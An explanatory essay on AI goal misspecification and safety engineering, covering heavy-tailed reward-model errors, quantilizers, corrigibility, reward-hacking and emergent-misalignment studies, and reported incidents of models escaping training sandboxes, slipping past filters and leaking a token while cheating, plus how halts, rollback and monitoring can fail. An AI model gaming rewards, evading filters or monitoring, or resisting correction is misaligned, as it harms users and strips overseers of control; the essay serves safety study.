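With light-tailed errors, half of the highest-scoring plan's score is error, but a wider search still finds better plans. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring plan is the one with the biggest error in its score, and it is about as good as a plan picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the system in their theorem is useless rather than dangerous. It would be dangerous if the plans with the biggest errors also tended to be harmful.

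Developers use a safeguard against such errors when they train language models on people's ratings. A reward model, a program that has learned to predict the ratings, scores the language model's answers. Training raises the score, but a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence,

KL = sum over all answers x of P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

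where Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) is the new one.

Heavy-tailed errors can defeat this safeguard because they let a model raise its average score with little KL divergence and no improvement in the true quality of its answers. Suppose the model originally gave an answer with an error above 1,000 points one time in a million, and now does so one time in 100. With the errors in the table, its average score rises by about 20 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. It could gain the same 20 points by giving answers with errors above a million points one time in 100,000, with a divergence of about 0.00015.

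Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores and found mostly light tails. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary answers roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for answers with extreme scores found only small gains. This is mildly reassuring, but neither model was large, and no search could cover more than a tiny part of the at least 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers.

Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, but its scores for mediocre plans vary widely. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a lucky mediocre plan than from an outstanding one. They think dependence of some kind explains why training too hard against a reward model made answers worse in earlier experiments.

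Current reward models are easy to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs of answers, one genuine and one written to exploit the scoring. On average, they scored the genuine answer higher in only 68% to 84% of pairs, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones.

A developer can prevent heavy tails by capping the score, but this may introduce another flaw. If a trading system's recorded loss can't exceed €1,000, the system has no incentive to stop a €1,000 loss from growing to €10 million.

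### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A system could also search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It works in three steps:

1. Start with a range of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank them by the proxy goal.
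3. Pick one at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative weights.

If q is 1%, the actions in the top 1% become 100 times as likely as before, and all the others become impossible. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely, so

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm ÷ q

If people's ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The risk is that high only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1% on the proxy goal. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on that goal.

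A quantilizer gives up some performance in exchange for this guarantee. With the light-tailed errors in the table above, a 1% quantilizer's choices have an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the best-scoring plan out of a million. With heavy-tailed errors, the quantilizer's average is about 0.2, which is better than the maximizer's 0.003 but still not much use.

The loss is greatest on work that people can hardly do. If a person would find a cure for a disease once in a trillion attempts, a 1% quantilizer would find it at most once in ten billion. A smaller q allows more original actions but weakens the guarantee. If q is one in a million, a disaster that ordinarily happens one time in a million could happen every time.

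The guarantee also depends on the quality of the ordinary behaviour it starts from. *When to use quantilization* defends using human behaviour on the grounds that a teacher may forget to forbid some failures, but will probably remember to forbid the mistakes they often make. This argument is less reassuring if ordinary actions occasionally do enormous harm, or if the system has learned a poor imitation of what people do.

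Repetition is a further problem. If the fleet of agents that takes a billion actions a day used 1% quantilizers, and ordinary actions did harm one time in a million, the limit would allow 100,000 harmful actions a day instead of 1,000. The limit is weaker for harm that depends on a combination of actions, because each separate choice can multiply the probability of that harm by 100. Ten choices could multiply it by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, so the limit would give no protection. The agent could keep the factor at 100 by choosing a whole plan at once, but it would then need a realistic range of complete human plans to choose from.

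### Are learned values so fragile?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that Yudkowsky's examples resemble the mistakes of someone writing down human values from memory. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs almost never generates a face without one. Grace expects a system that learns values from many examples to make small errors throughout rather than leave out a whole value.

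Small errors in how a goal weights things can be harmless. If the recommendation system's goal included all four quantities but gave revenue 10% too much weight, it would settle at about 5.4 for revenue and 4.9 for each of the others. The true value would be 19.98 instead of 20. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that a system would still produce a good world if it pursued everything people value, plus something else that could add only a little to its score.

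Grace adds that people's values differ, so a machine whose values were about as far from yours as another person's might be no worse than having that person in charge. Whether a machine's values are close enough is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a system that maximizes a goal looks for the outcome with the highest score. A system searching for the image that a face detector rated highest might well find one that no person would recognize as a face. The analogy therefore fits a quantilizer better than a maximizer. Grace also accepts that a system might learn quite different values and hide them during training, in which case the error could be of any size.

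### A system that helps correct itself

A goal doesn't have to be right from the start if the system helps people fix it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that such a system needs only a rough idea of what people want, because even a rough idea includes their wish for that idea to become more accurate. The system would then help improve itself and build successors that are easier to correct. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, instead of along a balance beam.

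Christiano distinguishes a corrigible system from one that accepts correction only because it happens to share people's long-term aims. The latter would have a reason to resist if its aims differed even slightly from theirs. A corrigible system switches off because its overseer wants it to, and Christiano thinks that wish is easy to predict. He acknowledges that learned corrigibility, like any other learned behaviour, can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that his argument is informal.

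Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar in their model. If people regularly update the goal to cover what currently matters most, and the system neither wastes resources nor changes the world too fast between updates, true value keeps rising until the things that matter most all matter equally. In the recommendation example, people would only have to stop the system at the midpoint. But if the system can waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The method also fails if the system interferes with the updates.

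*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that people can correct only the flaws they can detect. Builders who test a cargo ship on a lake can fix the leaks they find, but they must work out from theory whether it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI system may likewise behave well until it has helped run large research projects and reconsidered its own aims. If tests reveal 90% of the flaws in its goal, people can fix those, but repeating the same tests won't reveal the other 10%.

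This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. The essay goes further and concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail, but it bases that estimate on imagined ways a system could pass every test and go wrong later. It also warns that looking for such failures may lead people to overestimate the risk. There is little direct evidence either way. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that researchers had done essentially no experiments on his version of the idea.

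### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models difficult repairs in a sealed environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks and typically began after the model had got stuck trying to solve the task itself. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut from training environments where the answers had leaked. Because Gui selected hard tasks, the results don't show how often this happens in everyday work.

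*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

More capable models seem to exploit a given set of tests less. In *SpecBench* (2026), weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on hidden tests of the same software. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smallest for the strongest models, though it was never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better-designed rewards each reduced hacking, but the hacking rate was still 11.9% when both were combined with clean training data.

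This decline may not continue in practice, because people give more capable models harder work. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, how often it cheats depends on how hard its tasks are for it, and a superintelligence given impossible tasks could still cheat. Its cheating might also be harder to notice.

### Narrow flaws that spread

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code and found that the models began to misbehave in other ways. The altered version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions, in one case saying that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

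A referee notes in the paper's peer review file that the effect doesn't appear if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. The code is just as insecure when they ask for it, so the model seems to learn from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that later studies produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. One very small addition to a model's weights was enough. The effect is uneven across questions, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found signs that activity inside a model before the harmful training could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

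Repairing the damage can be difficult. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity towards honesty. The model scored higher on an honesty test than the original had, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 21% and 24%.

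The researchers in these experiments deliberately trained the models on bad examples, so the flaws were narrow but not small. This makes the results weak evidence against Grace, who was discussing small errors in learning from good examples. But they show that developers can't assume a flaw in one kind of work will stay there. A better test of Christiano's argument would be whether a model with such a flaw still helps people find and remove it.

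### When a goal error is tolerable

A flawed goal is tolerable at any level of capability if its error is small for every outcome the system could bring about. Suppose a system maximizes a proxy score that is always within 10% of the true value, and the best possible outcome is worth 100. That outcome scores at least 90, so the one the system chooses scores at least 90 too. The true value of its choice is therefore at least 90 ÷ 1.1, or about 82, however thoroughly it searches.

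A goal whose errors are small on average can still lead to disaster. If the goal gives its highest score to a disastrous outcome that is one in a trillion, a weak system will almost never find that outcome, but a powerful enough one will choose it every time. Tests can show that errors are small in ordinary situations, but a superintelligence could bring about many outcomes that no test had covered. Developers can come closer to keeping errors small everywhere by restricting the system to a narrow range of outcomes they understand well, such as those produced by valve settings within tested limits.

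For broader work, a goal error may still be tolerable if the system doesn't push its proxy score to the extreme, or if people can correct the goal in time. They can correct it only if the system doesn't resist and the harm builds slowly enough to notice. In the recommendation example, anyone who measured well-being would see it falling long before it dropped below its starting point. If the first visible harm were already irreversible, correction would come too late.

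## Errors that cannot be undone

People usually make a technology safer by studying its failures. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause, and airlines and manufacturers change their procedures or designs. If a failure killed everyone, or left people permanently unable to control what happened next, nobody could use the lesson. Even a low rate of such failures may be too high, because the total risk grows the longer the system runs.

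Let h₁ be the hazard rate in the first year, here the chance of an unrecoverable failure in that year. Let h₂ be the rate in the second year if nothing has failed yet, and so on. Then

chance of no failure in n years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If the risk of an irreversible error is 0.1% every year, the cumulative risk over a century is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If the annual risk starts at 0.1% but halves every decade, the first decade adds about 1 percentage point, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25, so the total never exceeds about 2%.

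| Yearly risk | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Constant 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1%, halving every decade | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A constant yearly risk of 0.01% starts ten times lower than a yearly risk of 0.1% that halves every decade, but after about 200 years its cumulative total is higher. Lasting safety therefore requires the combined yearly risk from all systems to keep falling, not just to be small. If each system's risk halves every decade while the number of systems doubles, the combined risk stays at 0.1% a year.

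### One chance

Yudkowsky and Soares think the hazard would be very high from the start. On the website If Anyone Builds It, they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seatbelts. *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarizes why their book expects a failure to be final. Power is useful for almost any goal, and people would compete with a superintelligence for resources and might switch it off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reasons to remove them.

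In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that humanity gets only one chance with artificial superintelligence (ASI). Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. A system strong enough to do so has an option the weaker systems lacked, so the weaker systems' good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion.

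His other examples come from space travel. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because leaked fuel vapours had built up during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers understood the physics, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months in space. Engineers could fix some problems with the Viking 1 lander after launch by sending it software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, including one to undo the mistake.

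These cases show that careful people can fail at something new, but not how often they do. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the bad update. A reader of Yudkowsky's post points out that each side in a war gets only one attempt, yet one often wins, so having a single chance doesn't by itself make failure likely. An AI system that tried to seize power might also get only one attempt, although the same reader doubts that defeating it would prevent later attempts.

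Success with the first superintelligence would not end the danger either. Another reader notes that a second and a third would follow, each with its own risk. Suppose the risks are independent and the first is 10%, the second 5%, the third 3.3%, and the nth 10%/n. Disaster is then certain eventually, and the cumulative chance of it passes 50% after about 530 systems. If the risk instead halves with each new system, the cumulative chance levels off at about 19%.

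### Why a breach is different

*Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018) contrasts AI safety with cybersecurity, which tries to reduce the number of successful attacks. If a bank's defences stop 99.9% of 10,000 attacks, 10 succeed, and the bank can usually restore its data, repay its customers and close the gaps. If the bank could not recover from even one successful attack, it would need defences that let through only about one attack in a million to have a 99% chance of surviving the same 10,000.

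Yampolskiy says the failures of narrow AI are about as serious as security breaches, and applies the stricter standard only to general AI. His claim that every security system eventually fails is true if the hazard rate is constant, but a defence that improves fast enough may never fail, as the 2% example shows. It is difficult to improve a defence without first suffering the failure it must prevent.

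### Learning from smaller failures

People may be able to learn from smaller failures instead. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes several people who take this view. Christiano expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Sam Marks suggests that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Joe Carlsmith thinks people might catch an AI system trying to take over and that they could learn from the attempt.

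Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough. He compares these people to the French generals who learned from the First World War, built the Maginot Line fortifications and lost in 1940, when German troops crossed the Ardennes forest faster than the generals had expected. As another reader observes, the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and historical analogies can't measure that.

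*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. In September, another OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment. The lessons from the earlier failures had not prevented this different one, but both were mild enough for the company to keep learning.

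People can learn from even a severe surprise if they survive it. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The designers lived to correct their calculations, but people who build a superintelligence might not survive an error of that size.

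### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the premise that humanity faces a single decisive test. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, but think people can prevent capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

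"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organizations will give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. In one example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone let such a system make important decisions. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how fast companies could expand testing on real roads. The game program AlphaZero learned in hours because it could practise against itself, where mistakes did no harm.

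Another of their examples is less reassuring. The company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why cautious fields adopt complex AI slowly, but hospitals had adopted it before anyone discovered the problem.

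Because some failures will happen anyway, they favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage. They want many people and organizations to control AI, since one failure could do enormous harm if a single AI agent ran almost every consumer device. They therefore oppose limiting powerful AI to a few developers. They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

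They also consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help establish whether it is. This affects the calculation at the start of the section. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a design has a fatal flaw, which would appear within ten years, and a 99% chance that it has none. The total risk is then 1% however long the system runs, and the hazard rate falls to zero after ten safe years. A flaw that appears only once the system has gained more power would not follow this pattern.

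### Speed and power

The single-chance argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even if systems improve gradually, at some point a failure kills the people who could have learned from it. But the argument assumes that people won't learn enough before then, which faster progress makes more likely. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year. A safety method that takes a year to develop and test would then be used on systems quite unlike those that prompted it.

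The argument also assumes that AI systems will gain enough power to defeat humanity, alone or together. Many superintelligences might keep one another in check, but Yudkowsky expects them to make deals that exclude people. He adds that if humanity relied on these checks and they failed, there would still be no second try. A Lawfare review of his book with Soares calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system.

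Narayanan and Kapoor can accept fast progress in AI research because they expect power to spread slowly even then. But they must assume that owners will resist the temptation to hand over power early, that good behaviour in minor jobs predicts good behaviour in major ones, and that AI systems can't gain power without permission. They also leave out military AI, a large omission because an army may accept risks that a hospital would not.

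Recent incidents cast doubt on the claim that the risks come much more from deploying AI than from developing it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. Nobody had deployed those agents to do this, and slow adoption by customers would not have stopped them. However, the incidents gave no system lasting power, so they don't refute the broader case for resilience.

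### How small errors become accidents

A failure can become catastrophic without any system seeking power. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can be rescheduled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

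Perrow's leading example was the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The main water pumps stopped, closed valves blocked the backup supply, and a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. None of the faults alone would have melted the core. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

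Safeguards can contribute to accidents by adding complexity. OpenAI once installed a monitoring service to improve reliability, and four minutes later the service overwhelmed the servers that controlled most of the company's large computer clusters. The outage lasted three hours, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. In another incident OpenAI describes, a circuit breaker, which stops operations when something looks wrong, paused some automatic changes to its computers. The changes queued up and all ran at once when the circuit breaker was released, disrupting service for about 30 minutes. These failures were minor, but they spread in the way Perrow described.

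Other researchers were more optimistic. A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations with remarkably few serious accidents. Their examples included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organizations train constantly, investigate near misses and give several people overlapping duties. In an emergency, whoever knows most takes charge, regardless of rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

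Perrow objected that complexity requires this kind of local freedom while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and that an organization can't fully have both. Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of alarming near misses behind an apparently excellent safety record.

AI companies can copy many habits of high-reliability organizations, such as reporting near misses. But aircraft carrier crews improve through thousands of landings, and nobody would have comparable practice with the first superintelligence. Junior sailors also have a few seconds to act, whereas if AI agents respond to one another in milliseconds, people will have to rely on automatic safeguards, which add complexity.

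### Keeping errors recoverable

Engineers can leave time to correct a mistake by making actions reversible. For example, a database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. Rollback, which restores an earlier version of a system, helps when the error is in the software. In July 2025 a faulty code change reached a cluster that OpenAI used mainly for low-priority work but also for some of its public services. Engineers quickly restored the old code, and the worst disruption lasted about 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025).

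A system's owner can roll back only the things they control. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI model published a researcher's access token, a kind of password, while trying to cheat on a math task. The company could cancel a leaked token but could not undo anything a stranger had already done with it.

Limits on scale reduce the harm an error can do before anyone notices. If each agent in the imaginary fleet could spend at most €10,000 a day, one agent would need 1,000 days to lose €10 million. But 1,000 agents with the same systematic error could lose that much in a day, so the fleet also needs a limit on its total spending. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the principle of least privilege, which gives each system only the access it needs for its task, and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions.

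Staged release, which exposes a few users to a new version before everyone gets it, protects well against common errors but much less well against rare ones. Suppose the fleet's owner tries a new version on 0.1% of its billion daily actions. A flaw that causes one grave error per 100,000 actions would cause about 10 during a one-day trial, and 10,000 a day after a full release. A flaw that causes one per billion would have only a 0.1% chance of appearing in the trial, and would cause about one grave error a day after a full release.

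### OpenAI's pause and halt system

In the September escape, according to TechSpot, a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. It was trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

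OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that such training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If that system goes down, the models stop too.

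At a billion actions a day, the imaginary fleet would take about 400,000 actions during a 35-second halt, compared with about 100 million during a halt of two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the model. If detection again took 15 minutes, the fleet would take another 10 million actions before the halt began, so faster detection would now help far more than a faster halt.

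### Which safeguards weaken as capability grows

Permissions and filters become less effective as a system gets better at finding gaps in them, as OpenAI's model did. Physical disconnection is harder to defeat, but a useful system has to pass its results to people, who may act on bad advice. That risk depends partly on how persuasive the system is. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions also becomes a weaker safeguard.

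Staged release is less effective if a system can recognize a trial and behave differently afterwards, as is monitoring if the system can hide what it is doing. Rollback can restore a damaged database only if the system has not also damaged the backups. If the system has sent a copy of itself to someone else's computer, rollback cannot recall the copy and a halt system cannot stop it.

Limits on money, computing power and materials are more reliable, because they restrict harm without requiring anyone to predict what the system will do. But a more capable system can achieve more with the same resources, so the limits would have to tighten as capability grew, while owners would have a commercial reason to loosen them.

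A safe default state can also become less safe as people come to depend on the system. OpenAI can stop a research model with little disruption to anyone else. If hospitals and power grids relied on an AI system from minute to minute, switching it off could cause a disaster even if the system did not resist.

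## Estimating very small error rates before deployment

If people can't safely switch off a system once they depend on it, they need to know beforehand how often it is likely to fail. Testing it many times and counting the failures works well for common errors, but measuring rare ones can take more trials than anyone can run. Even if the system passes every trial, its error rate may not be zero.

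### The rule of three

If a system has error rate p and its trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record makes a given error rate implausible if a system with that rate would rarely achieve such a record. Statisticians usually take "rarely" to mean 5% of the time, so the highest rate that is still plausible is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

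Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes 1,000 trials without an error, the rule of three lets us say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The 95% describes the test rather than the system. It means that a system with a higher error rate would get through all 1,000 trials without an error at most 5% of the time. If a company tests 20 versions that are all just over the limit, it can expect about one of them to pass.

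In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then check a weekly sample. If they find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it is probably below 0.6%. If physicians notice only half of the mistakes, both limits double.

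The record may include errors. One error in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to 6.3/n. Utah has a separate pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. The sample was small, and a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. But a system that drew objections in 9% of cases would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting through 100 cases without an objection.

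A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for Nolla's system, which can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but it would be far too high for a system whose mistakes could kill people.

### Billions of hours

Aviation standards allow a catastrophic failure of a given kind about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone takes about three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft would need 340,000 years, and 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years. Engineers would also have to start the test again after changing the software, unless they could show that the change made no difference.

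Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and also examined two shortcuts. The first extrapolates from the growing gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, but observing very long gaps still takes a very long time. The second multiplies the failure rates of several separately written programs, which works only if the programs fail independently.

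Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead people to expect. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that every possible hazard rate is equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t ÷ (t + s)

A program that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of getting through the next year without failing, and the same is true for any other length of time. To be 99.9% sure that a program will get through a ten-hour flight, the assessor needs about 10,000 failure-free hours.

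Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, made similar calculations for self-driving cars. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise requires nearly 100 deaths.

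AI agents can collect trials much faster. The imaginary fleet takes three billion actions in three days. But if its rate of grave errors were one in a billion actions, it would make about three grave errors in that time, each costing €10 million. A simulation would provide the estimate without the damage if it was realistic and something checked all three billion actions correctly.

Even a 99% success rate is hard to establish. Confirming it for tasks of one length would take 300 tasks without a failure, more than the 228 tasks of all lengths in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 test set. METR does not publish 99% time horizons, partly because it would need more tasks and partly because it is hard to get reliable human times for the very short tasks involved. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but we don't know how long the 99% horizons are.

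### Adding other evidence

Regulators approve airliner software without billions of hours of testing because they also consider how engineers designed and checked it. Bayes' theorem can combine such evidence with test results, but it normally needs a probability for every possible error rate, which few experts could honestly provide. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed a less demanding method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states one belief, such as being 90% sure that the error rate is at most one in 100,000. The calculation then uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that belief.

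Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the error rate is at most ε, and suppose the claim to be tested is that the rate is at most p, a less demanding limit. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the stricter limit has a rate of exactly ε, and one that doesn't has a rate just above p, where testing is least likely to expose it. After n trials without a failure,

confidence in the claim ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

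If ε is one in 100,000, the assessor needs this many clean trials to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most one in 1,000:

| Initial confidence (θ) | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,970 |
| 75% | 1,860 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the claim still needs almost all of the 3,000 trials that the rule of three requires. One who starts at 95% needs none, but only because they already believed the claim. The same proportions apply in aviation, where an assessor who was 90% sure that the failure rate was a hundred times lower than the limit would still need about 750 million hours.

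The initial confidence needs supporting evidence. A proof that a program meets its specification can provide much of it, but developers of a large neural network have less evidence because they can't read what the network has learned. The method also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure.

A safety case combines all of the evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a test, a proof or a measurement. For example, the claim that an assistant won't permanently destroy a company's data might rest on three others: the database rejects the assistant's deletion commands, the assistant can't access the backups, and engineers have recently restored a backup successfully.

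*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, the developer could argue that the system will behave well even though it could cause a catastrophe, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test but fails once a system is capable enough. The last is incomplete until someone also shows that the advisers are trustworthy.

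A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork instead of using it to look for danger.

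### Testing where failures are likely

Researchers can estimate a low error rate with fewer trials if they know where the errors tend to occur. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million randomly chosen trials. They reduced the number with importance sampling, which tests risky inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. The estimate is the average over all trials of

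(probability of the input in use ÷ probability of the input in the test) × (1 if the system failed, 0 if not)

For example, suppose one input in 10,000 contains a certain fraction, and the model fails on 10% of those inputs and never on others. Its error rate is one in 100,000. A tester who includes the fraction in half of 2,000 trials will see about 100 failures. The tester counts each as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, of a failure, and 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000 gives the correct rate. The estimate is about as precise as one from 10 million random trials.

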